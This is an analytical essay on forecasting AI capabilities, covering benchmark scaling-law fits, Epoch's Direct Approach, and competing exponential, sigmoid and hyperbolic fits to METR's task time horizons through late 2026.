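OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecast of a score. OpenAI first forecast GPT-4's loss on internal code kept out of the training data. It did this by fitting a power law with a floor to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted the curve shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run. The forecast was very accurate.

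For the score, OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, and models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted the formula

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how hard the smaller models found them. It registered its forecasts before training ended. They were accurate for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI plotted, and nearly as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

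Two choices made this forecast easier. First, OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough attempts, because it could not estimate very low pass rates. This avoids the flat part of the S-curve but leaves out the problems where a new ability would appear. Second, OpenAI forecast the average log pass rate, which does not determine the test score. A model that passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has the same average log pass rate as a model that passes both 30% of the time, but the first solves 50% of the problems on average and the second 30%.

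OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of a task that tests abilities that are still hard to predict. The task asks whether a bet was worth making regardless of how it turned out. OpenAI's earlier models got worse at it as they got bigger, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. Extrapolating the earlier trend would have forecast a lower score than GPT-4 achieved. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's fits in detail, because it published compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

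Meta extrapolated further in compute. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it trained small models with 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations and forecast the score of a model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 3,800 times the largest of those amounts. It used a straight line to predict the log-probability of the correct answer from compute, and a sigmoid to predict accuracy from that log-probability. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was only slightly below the final model's score.

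Meta fitted the sigmoid partly to its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs, so the second step had data from higher up the curve. Strong models also score close to the ceiling on ARC Challenge (GPT-4 got 96.3%), where even a rough sigmoid can't be far off. Meta plotted a forecast of this kind only for ARC Challenge.

A small adjustment to the training recipe could change the shape of such a curve. In the same project, Meta found that ending training with a little high-quality maths and code raised the GSM8K score of its 8-billion-parameter model by 24.0% but made a negligible difference to its 405-billion-parameter model. A team that used this step on its small runs would see higher scores at the start of the curve and so forecast too slow an improvement.

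### One curve or two

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried to do without the loss altogether. They trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted scores on twelve tests directly to compute, with

−log Q = A / C^a

where Q is the accuracy. This has the same form as OpenAI's formula, but it applies to the score of the whole test. It needs only two constants and gives an S-shaped curve that rises to 100%. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero. They estimated the guessing level from ten tiny models.

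Their rival formula, a broken neural scaling law with one break, has six constants. They fitted both formulas to runs that used 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ operations, but limited the power law to runs that scored at least five points above chance. They then forecast the scores of held-out models that used up to 6.7 times as much compute. The errors below are percentages of the actual score.

| Test | Power law | Broken law |
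|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 2.37% | 7.00% |
| ARC Challenge | 1.30% | 2.86% |
| Winogrande | 1.64% | 4.93% |
| TriviaQA | 6.17% | 10.13% |
| GSM8K | 9.67% | 13.90% |
| HumanEval | 5.11% | 8.29% |
| SciQ | 0.55% | 0.49% |
| PIQA | 1.86% | 1.06% |
| HellaSwag | 3.74% | 2.15% |
| WebQS | 7.28% | 1.46% |
| LAMBADA | 3.45% | 0.58% |
| LBPP | 13.43% | 6.70% |
| Average | 4.72% | 4.96% |

The power law was more accurate on six tests and the broken law on the other six. Their average errors are nearly equal, but the choice matters for each test. Always picking the better formula would have given an average error of 3.2%, and always picking the worse one, 6.5%. The kind of test doesn't indicate which formula to pick, since the power law was more accurate on one set of programming problems (HumanEval) and less accurate on the other (LBPP).

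Krajewski and colleagues also compared these formulas with two-stage methods, which use compute to predict the log-probability of the correct answer, then use that log-probability to predict the score. The averages in this comparison match those of five multiple-choice tests.

| Method | In-sample RMSE | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.011 | 1.96% |
| Broken law | 0.007 | 2.71% |
| Two-stage, linear link | 0.023 | 6.67% |
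| Two-stage, logistic link | 0.017 | 6.35% |

The broken law fits best but forecasts worse than the simple power law, which in-sample error can't reveal. The two-stage methods forecast worst. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up from one stage to the next, because every link they tried between a measure of loss and a score fitted well by itself, with an R² above 0.95. They also say that the two-stage methods often fit the training runs better. Compared with the broken law, that was true of the logistic version on ARC Challenge, but on average both two-stage versions fitted worse.

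These results don't contradict Meta's. They cover a 6.7-fold jump in compute, far shorter than Meta's 3,800-fold one, and Meta could use older models to fill in the upper part of its link between loss and test scores. Krajewski and colleagues also found that forecasts for each test became unreliable below a threshold of compute, which was much higher for the two-stage methods. The data mix matters too, since training on general web text alone left scores on code and maths at the level of guessing at every budget up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, with no trend to fit.

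### Sigmoids against broken power laws

Forecasters have argued on AI forums about which type of curve to fit to test scores. Advocates of broken power laws say that sigmoids extrapolate badly. One reader summarized their method as plotting the logarithm of the remaining error (the best possible score minus the actual one) against the logarithm of compute, finding the last stretch of points that lie on a line, and extending that line.

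In the example above, the team with the linear-looking scores has errors of 50% at 10²² operations and 24% at 3.2 × 10²². Extending the line through these two points on log-log axes predicts a score of 97.3% at 10²⁴, while the true score is 99.0%. That is a decent forecast for a method that uses only two points and doesn't assume a sigmoid.

The objection is that real scores are too noisy to find the last straight stretch reliably. A suggested remedy is to fit only scores above about 50%, but this would exclude every GSM8K score in the Delphi series.

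The disagreement is about whether progress in the lower half of the S-curve helps predict the upper half. In a symmetric sigmoid it does, because one constant sets the steepness of both halves. A broken power law lets each part have its own slope, so small models that still score near chance can't help much in forecasting how fast large ones approach the ceiling.

Comparisons so far don't settle which curve better predicts test scores from loss. When Hu and colleagues gave both forms the true loss, the logistic curve did better on six of the ten tests they listed and the broken law on four. *Universal scaling law* (2026) compared a sigmoid with a power law fitted to the log-odds of a correct answer on HellaSwag, a test that asks models to choose the likeliest ending to a passage. The two curves were similar within the data, but they could still give different forecasts beyond it.

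### How many tests follow a regular trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) asked in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* how often a regular link exists between loss and test score. They looked at three factors: the data used for training and for measuring the loss, the test, and the details of the experiment.

Lourie and colleagues first re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study whose researchers had reported that scores follow a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. They sorted the other 28 into five groups: tests where scores fell with scale, rose and then fell (or the reverse), were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

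Lourie and colleagues got the 39% by classifying curves by shape, and they did not test forecasts. They counted a jump as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, although a sigmoid might fit it well once the jump has been observed. They also gave every test equal weight, including tasks from BIG-bench, a very mixed collection. Krajewski and colleagues instead chose twelve popular tests and dropped runs near chance when fitting the power law. Each study can therefore be right about the tests it used.

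Measuring loss on a different text can reverse a comparison between training sets. Models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, fell on the same HellaSwag curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed far better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, measuring loss on code instead of C4 changed which collection came out ahead. If a team used such a curve to choose its training data, its choice would depend partly on an arbitrary decision about which text to measure loss on.

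The shape of the trend can also change between experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared the earlier study with 200 checkpoints from another project, which shared ten of its tests. On three of these the trend looked different:

- CommonsenseQA scores went up and down with scale in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. The first study had used fewer answer choices.
- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The trend was visible over the wider range of the first.
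- MMLU rose in both, but with different amounts of noise and a different shape.

The BoolQ case shows the flat part of the S-curve example in real data. Lourie and colleagues add that better ways of measuring and fitting may make such forecasts more reliable, just as neural network training became more reliable.

### Forecasting from scores near zero

*Hinted Scaling Laws*, the November 2026 study by van Adrichem and colleagues, addresses the problem of small models that score almost nothing. On AIME, a mathematics competition, a sigmoid fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models forecast a score of nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%.

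Van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier by adding hints and work back to the original version:

1. They put part of a worked solution into the prompt, either its opening or the whole text with random words hidden. The hint level H runs from 0 (no hint) to 1 (the full solution).
2. They score every small model at eleven hint levels.
3. They fit one curve to all these scores, a sigmoid of β₁·log C + β₂·H + β₃ with an adjustable floor and ceiling.
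4. They set H to zero and C to the compute of the large model, and read off the forecast.

The method assumes that a hint acts like extra compute. If a hint multiplied the odds of success by 1,000 in the example above, the models that scored 0.01%, 0.1% and 1.0% would score 9%, 50% and 91%, which is enough to show how steep the curve is.

Hints reduced the error of the Qwen2.5 forecast from 88 points to 3. In seventeen of nineteen forecasts with these two kinds of hint, the hinted forecast for the largest model was more accurate than the plain sigmoid, and the median error across all nineteen fell from 21 points to 4.3. Another kind of hint, tested on Delphi, has a stronger model help choose each token. With this hint, a forecast fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations came within 3 points of the GSM8K score of the model trained with 10²³, while a plain sigmoid fitted to the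 same models was 13 points too low.

This is the best evidence so far that a team can forecast scores from models that mostly fail the test, but it has weaknesses. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose their formula after seeing every model's scores, including the largest model's, so these are retrospective tests, unlike OpenAI's registered forecasts. On Delphi, forecasts using the two prompt-based hints had substantial errors in opposite directions when extrapolating more than tenfold, and averaging them cancelled much of the error. The forecasts with the stronger model also needed several training runs per budget. With only the original run at each budget, the mean error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also needs written solutions, which are scarce for the hardest problems.

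### Skipping the test altogether

In 2023 the research institute Epoch published the Direct Approach, a method for estimating a model's capability from its loss without any benchmark curve. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains it step by step. The method estimates how much text a judge would have to read to be 90% sure whether a human or a model wrote it. If that is more text than a scientific paper contains, the model can write papers that pass for human ones, and Epoch counts it as being as good at science as a human scientist.

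The loss gives an estimate of how much text an ideal judge would need to tell a model's writing from a human's. If the floor of the scaling law is the true unpredictability of human text, the excess loss is the average evidence, in nats per token, that separates human text from the model's. Going from even odds to 90% certainty takes ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, Chinchilla's excess loss is 0.25 nats per token, so the judge would need about nine tokens.

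Human judges need more text than an ideal judge to tell a model's writing from a person's, so Epoch multiplies the ideal judge's length by a slowdown factor. Nobody has measured this factor, so Epoch treats it as an adjustable guess. If the factor is 10, a model writing a 5,000-token paper has to go undetected by an ideal judge for 500 tokens, which takes an excess loss of 0.0044. By the published constants, that requires about 1.2 × 10³⁵ operations.

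This result is very sensitive to the scaling law's constants. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, the exponent b is 0.37 instead of 0.28, so extra data reduces the excess loss faster. The same calculation then gives about 3 × 10³² operations, about 400 times fewer.

Epoch treats its threshold as an upper limit, since a model might transform science without imitating scientists perfectly, for instance by working in better ways than people do. The limit holds only under several assumptions:

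- A model that nobody can tell from a human at some task is as competent as the human.
- A scaling law measured on web text also holds for scientific writing, and far beyond the compute of any run used to fit it.
- Text behaves like a process whose statistics stay constant, so that a long enough sample represents the whole.

Epoch forecast dates by combining the threshold with projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. The version that Convergence Analysis describes gave a 50% chance of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution by 2033 and a 79% chance by 2100. Convergence Analysis varied the slowdown factor and the required length of text in Epoch's interactive model and found the forecast fairly sensitive to both.

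## Forecasts that extend capability trends over time

Epoch's Direct Approach needed a scaling law, a threshold and a projection of compute to forecast a date. Many forecasters instead plot a measure of capability against the release dates of successive models, fit a curve and extend it. They still have to choose a functional form, usually from only 10 to 20 data points, and different forms fitted to the same points can give forecasts that differ by years.

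### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind uses METR's 50% time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organization posts its estimates, describes the procedure:

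1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses an estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are constants for that model.
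4. The constant h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

The horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, not by how long the agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean that a model passes every task of that length half the time. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

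### A straight line through the logarithms

METR then plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line by least squares:

log h = b₀ + b₁ × release date

A straight line on this scale represents exponential growth, with a doubling time of log 2 divided by b₁. In March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

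The trend line fits well, but the date is only a proxy for compute, algorithms and investment, so the slope can change when growth in any of them changes. If compute and better algorithms each supplied half of the growth behind a four-month doubling time, and spending on compute then stopped growing, the doubling time would rise to eight months.

The slope has changed. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR added longer tasks in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster pace partly to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models practise tasks and learn from their successes. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027,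 once this training took up a sizable share of compute. Developers can multiply a small budget quickly, but a large one can grow only about as fast as total spending.

### A sigmoid with its turning point in the past

Exponential growth has to end eventually, and forecasters usually model the slowdown with a sigmoid, such as a logistic curve. METR considered a logistic curve and rejected it because the growth in time horizons showed no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

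Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint from February 2026, reached a different conclusion from METR's own data. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted

h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

where d is the release date, σ is the logistic function and γ is the ceiling. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint came out. The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. In minutes, that is a typical miss of about 5 for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential.

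This comparison favours the sigmoid, partly because it has three constants and the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues also fitted the sigmoid to the raw horizons and scored both curves on those, whereas METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues did not report an exponential refitted to the raw horizons, which would have shown how much of the difference in fit came from the scale and how much from the form of the curve.

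Ge and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They called the comparison unfair because the methods minimized different errors, noted that every score was in-sample, and accepted that continued exponential growth was plausible. They said they aimed "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts" rather than to make a rigorous forecast of their own. But in the abstract they went further and argued that the data do not support exponential growth, even over shorter periods, a claim that an in-sample comparison can't establish.

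A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR put OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at 92 minutes and Grok 4, released in July, at 110 minutes. The curve's value at its early June inflection must have been about 100 minutes, so its ceiling was roughly 200 minutes.

Three models are enough to show how much that ceiling depends on the last point. o3 (92 minutes), GPT-5 (137 minutes) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (162 minutes) were released at almost equal intervals of 15 to 16 weeks. The reciprocal of a logistic curve is a constant plus a decaying exponential, so the ratio of successive differences between the reciprocals gives the ceiling, just as the ratio of successive differences gave the floor in the four-point example.

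| Horizon assumed for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Ceiling of a logistic curve through the three models |
|---|---|
| 162 minutes (METR's estimate) | 3 hours |
| 180 minutes | 4.3 hours |
| 195 minutes | 9.5 hours |
| 204 minutes | none (exactly exponential) |

An error of about 25% in a single time horizon is enough to switch the forecast between an imminent plateau and unlimited growth. METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes for that horizon. Fitting the curve to 15 AI models instead of three doesn't help much, because the early models had horizons of seconds or minutes and barely affect a fit to raw values.

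### How later models compared with the curve

METR published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 that was above the ceiling on 19 December 2025, nearly seven weeks before the preprint appeared. The preprint used data only up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The horizons in the table are METR's estimates as of March 2026, as collected in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026).

| Model | Added by METR | 50% horizon | Multiple of a 200-minute ceiling |
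|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 4.9 hours | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 February 2026 | 5.9 hours | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20 February 2026 | 5.8 hours | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.6 |

METR had also changed its tasks since the data that Ge and colleagues used, so the two sets of horizons are not on exactly the same scale. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is so wide because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test the model. METR tried other reasonable analyses, such as using only private tasks or correcting for noise in the human times. Combining these two changes lowered the estimate to between 5 and 6 hours, depending on the curve. Even the lowest of these figures is well above a ceiling of three hours and twenty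 minutes.

The original exponential trend also predicted too low a value. Starting from 162 minutes in November 2025 and doubling every seven months, the horizon would have been only about 3.5 hours in February 2026. Opus 4.6 exceeded that by almost as wide a margin as it exceeded the sigmoid forecast. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

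Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* compares the preprint with official forecasts of solar power, which year after year predicted that growth was about to level off. It agrees that every exponential ends, but argues that forecasters have no reason to expect the end just when they are looking. When forecasters don't know the mechanism, it recommends Lindy's law, under which a process has an even chance of continuing for as long as it has already lasted. In the version it uses, a trend that has lasted a years has a probability of a/(a + b) of lasting another b years. Under this formula, a seven-year-old trend has a 22% chance of ending within two years.

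The rule helps correct for a sigmoid fitted too early, but its result depends on when the trend began. If the faster growth since 2024 counts as a new trend, that trend is two years old, and the rule gives a 50% chance that it will end within the next two years.

### Curves that reach infinity

Other forecasters have made the opposite mistake. Exponential growth in the horizon H follows dH/dt = kH. If better models speed up research in proportion to H, the equation becomes dH/dt = kH². Its solution, H = 1/(k(t₁ − t)), is a hyperbola that becomes infinite at the date t₁. A more general version is H = A/(t₁ − t)^q.

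Soon after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong argued that a hyperbola with a singularity in the near future fitted METR's data better than an exponential. A user who replied checked the code and found a mismatch like the one in the sigmoid comparison. The code fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on the raw scale.

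| Curve | Fitted to | Total squared error on raw horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | raw horizons | 0.209 |
| Exponential | logarithms | 1.292 |
| Exponential | raw horizons | 0.107 |
| Hyperbola | logarithms | about 6.9 |

Refitting the exponential to the raw horizons cut its error twelvefold, to about half that of the hyperbola. The exponential also won when both curves were fitted to logarithms. The original poster agreed that the comparison was wrong and corrected the post. The gap between the sigmoid and METR's exponential in Ge and colleagues' comparison also happened to be about twelvefold. The data differ, so the sigmoid's advantage may not have come from the choice of scale, but that choice alone can produce a gap that large.

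The reply also left open whether the trend was exponential. A double exponential looked almost the same over the observed dates but predicted much faster growth. A sigmoid fitted about as well by eye and had a lower error, but predicted much slower growth.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, also relied partly on a curve that reaches infinity. One of its forecasting methods extended METR's 80% horizon until it reached the level of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth and 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, later doublings take 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. All the doublings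 together take 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point.

Solving for the horizon after t months gives

H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

This is the general hyperbola above, with q = 6.58. The table compares it with an exponential that has the same start and a constant doubling time.

| Months after the start | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
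| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | about 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

After a year the curves differ by about 20%, which is much less than the uncertainty in one measured horizon. After three years they differ by a factor of more than 150.

A computational physicist published a critique of the model on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its main objection was that the date of the singularity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% figure, so even starting from a horizon of one nanosecond would not change it. The forecasters had treated the 10% as certain and given little evidence for it. The critique also pointed out that the "exponential" option was not exponential, because the model added a speed-up from AI-assisted research to every curve. When projected back in time, that speed-up implied a much larger gain since 2022 than the 3% to 30% that one of the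 forecasters had estimated.

A physicist fitted two superexponential curves with three constants each to METR's 11 points. The fits were nearly identical, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months.

Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, read the critique before publication. He agreed with some of it, disagreed on method and philosophy, and promised changes to the write-up. He withdrew one argument for the superexponential curve, and his updated model treats the 10% as uncertain. He also agreed that a graph published with the scenario did not represent the model. More broadly, the team responded that it preferred its other forecasting method, which adds estimates of the gaps between a benchmark and real work. The physicist thought that method was worse, because it had more guessed constants and the simulation did not use the benchmark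 curve displayed with it.

A commenter on tdo's post read that graph as predicting an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the time, was 42 minutes. The simple curve in the table did much better, giving 78 minutes for ten months after April 2025. The exponential gives 70, which is about what METR measured for Opus 4.6. These measurements are evidence against the published graph, but they don't show which of the two curves is more accurate.

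### Four shapes that fit equally well

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* is a reanalysis from early 2026 meant to compare trend shapes on equal terms. METR first estimates each model's horizon, then fits a line to the estimates. The reanalysis did both at once using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In this method, each model has an ability, each task has a difficulty that tends to rise with its length, and the gap between them determines the chance of success. Unlike METR's method, it allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

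The reanalysis modeled ability over time with four alternative curve shapes. On METR's scale, a straight-line increase in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. All four shapes fitted the data about equally well, but they reach long horizons at very different dates. The 125-year horizon is a threshold from later work by the *AI 2027* forecasters.

| Shape of ability over time | Constants | One-month horizon, mean date | 125-year horizon, mean date | 95% interval for 125 years |
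|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating (S-curve) | 4 | almost never | almost never | none |

The line and the quadratic give mean forecast dates for reaching 125 years that differ by two and a half years. Each forecast's interval assumes that its curve has the right shape. The reanalysis also fitted a curve with a singularity, but the estimated date of the singularity hardly moved from the one assumed beforehand, so the data contained almost no information about it.

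The score used to compare the four shapes estimates how well each would predict a single left-out observation, so it mostly tests interpolation, as random cross-validation does.

In the comments, a METR researcher noted that the reanalysis had used only the newer data, and guessed that a line or a slightly faster power law would fit best over the whole period since 2019. Repeating the analysis with all the data still gave scores too close to distinguish the curve shapes, but the older models put a kink in the trend that no single smooth curve fit well.

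The discussion showed more uncertainty about the 80% horizon. For what seems to have been Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty for its length, and 5 minutes for a random task of that length. METR's estimate was 42 minutes. Using the random-task estimate instead of the typical-task one moves the trend line's date for a 125-year horizon at 80% success back by 20 months, from December 2032 to August 2034.

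### Testing the forms on later dates

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight functional forms to each of four capability measures and tested how well they predicted the results of later models. The measures were METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks; an index of mathematics tests; and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

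| Form | Formula for the measure y at time t |
|---|---|
| One line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | one line, or a line with a single break, chosen by BIC |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Since y is the logarithm of METR's horizon, a single straight line in y means the horizon grows exponentially, and an exponential curve in y means it grows double-exponentially.

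The test was expanding-window validation, which for METR's horizons worked as follows:

1. Fit every form to the models released up to January 2024.
2. Use each fitted curve to predict the later models, and record its root-mean-square error at several distances: the next model alone, and all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months.
3. Add one more model to the fitted data and repeat until the data run out.
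4. Average the errors for each form at each distance.

Epoch chose the six-month distance as its main criterion in advance, so that the results could not influence the choice. A longer distance would have been closer to a real forecast but would have left few windows to average. Epoch also repeated the analysis with four versions of the data, to check that it was not mistaking a faster pace of releases for faster progress. To see whether the winner was clear, it dropped individual models or blocks of days and counted how often another form came first.

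Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, compared with a single line through the data since 2023. On the fourth, WeirdML, one line predicted best. Epoch suggested that this was because WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that developers had not trained for. However, WeirdML also had only about a year of earlier data in which to detect a change. Across the other three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast.

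However, several other accelerating forms did about as well on any one measure, so Epoch could not identify a precise growth rate. The predictions of a line that steepens once and a curve that keeps steepening are similar six months out but diverge over several years, and two years of data are too short to test that difference.

The reasoning split's win also needs some discounting, because the people who listed the candidate forms knew about later models, even though the constants in each window were fitted without them. In April 2026, Epoch knew that reasoning models had appeared in late 2024 and that progress had sped up around then. A forecaster in January 2024 would have had no reason to include a reasoning split. The test shows that the split describes the change well, but it can't show that anyone could have forecast it.

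### The trends at the end of 2026

By May 2026, the leading models had outgrown METR's tasks, and METR warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

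The comparison below shows the forecasts and the outcome a year after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in Ge and colleagues' data. The exponential forecasts start from that model's 162 minutes.

| Curve | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025 | about 3.3 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 8.9 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 4 months | 22 hours |
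| METR's update | about 40 hours (one working week) |

METR changed its tasks over the year, which could explain part of the gap, but no plausible change of tasks would make the sigmoid forecast accurate. The horizon was also already at the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast for the end of the year.

Ge and colleagues' second model multiplied the abilities of a base model by the gains from reasoning, with each following its own sigmoid. They proved that a product of sigmoids with staggered inflections can look exponential until the last inflection passes and then flattens. The fitted curve put the inflection for reasoning in June 2026. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened toward a plateau. The November update shows no plateau, so this forecast has also failed so far. The idea behind it is harder to refute, because Ge and colleagues expected progress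 to continue if another breakthrough arrived but gave no way of predicting one.

Forecasts that extended a trend have mostly been too low. One example is a forecast of the no-CoT horizon, the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers gave a median forecast that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that GPT-6 Astra's horizon was probably already 15 to 40 minutes.

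Reanalyses of METR's data suggest that the estimated growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The check did not test whether more skilled people were timed on the harder tasks, a bias that could make the doubling time wrong too.

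The unit of measurement can also distort a trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Steady progress would have looked unusually fast while the leading models were in the 2-to-30-minute range, and then slower. METR's measured growth instead sped up after they had passed that range, so the unevenness doesn't explain the acceleration.

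Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now top Epoch's index. How the index is growing is still in dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined both internal and public models, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, and no change in the rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by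 a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the points quite well. The three readings are similar for the past year but diverge considerably over the next three years.

The newer data therefore fit a steeper trend since 2024 better than an early plateau or METR's original seven-month line. For time horizons, a straight line on a logarithmic scale still describes that steeper trend adequately, since doubling every 3.6 months is the same as the tenfold annual growth estimated at the start of the year. The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted has not appeared, and there is no clear evidence of hyperbolic growth. A gently curved quadratic would fit as well as the line.

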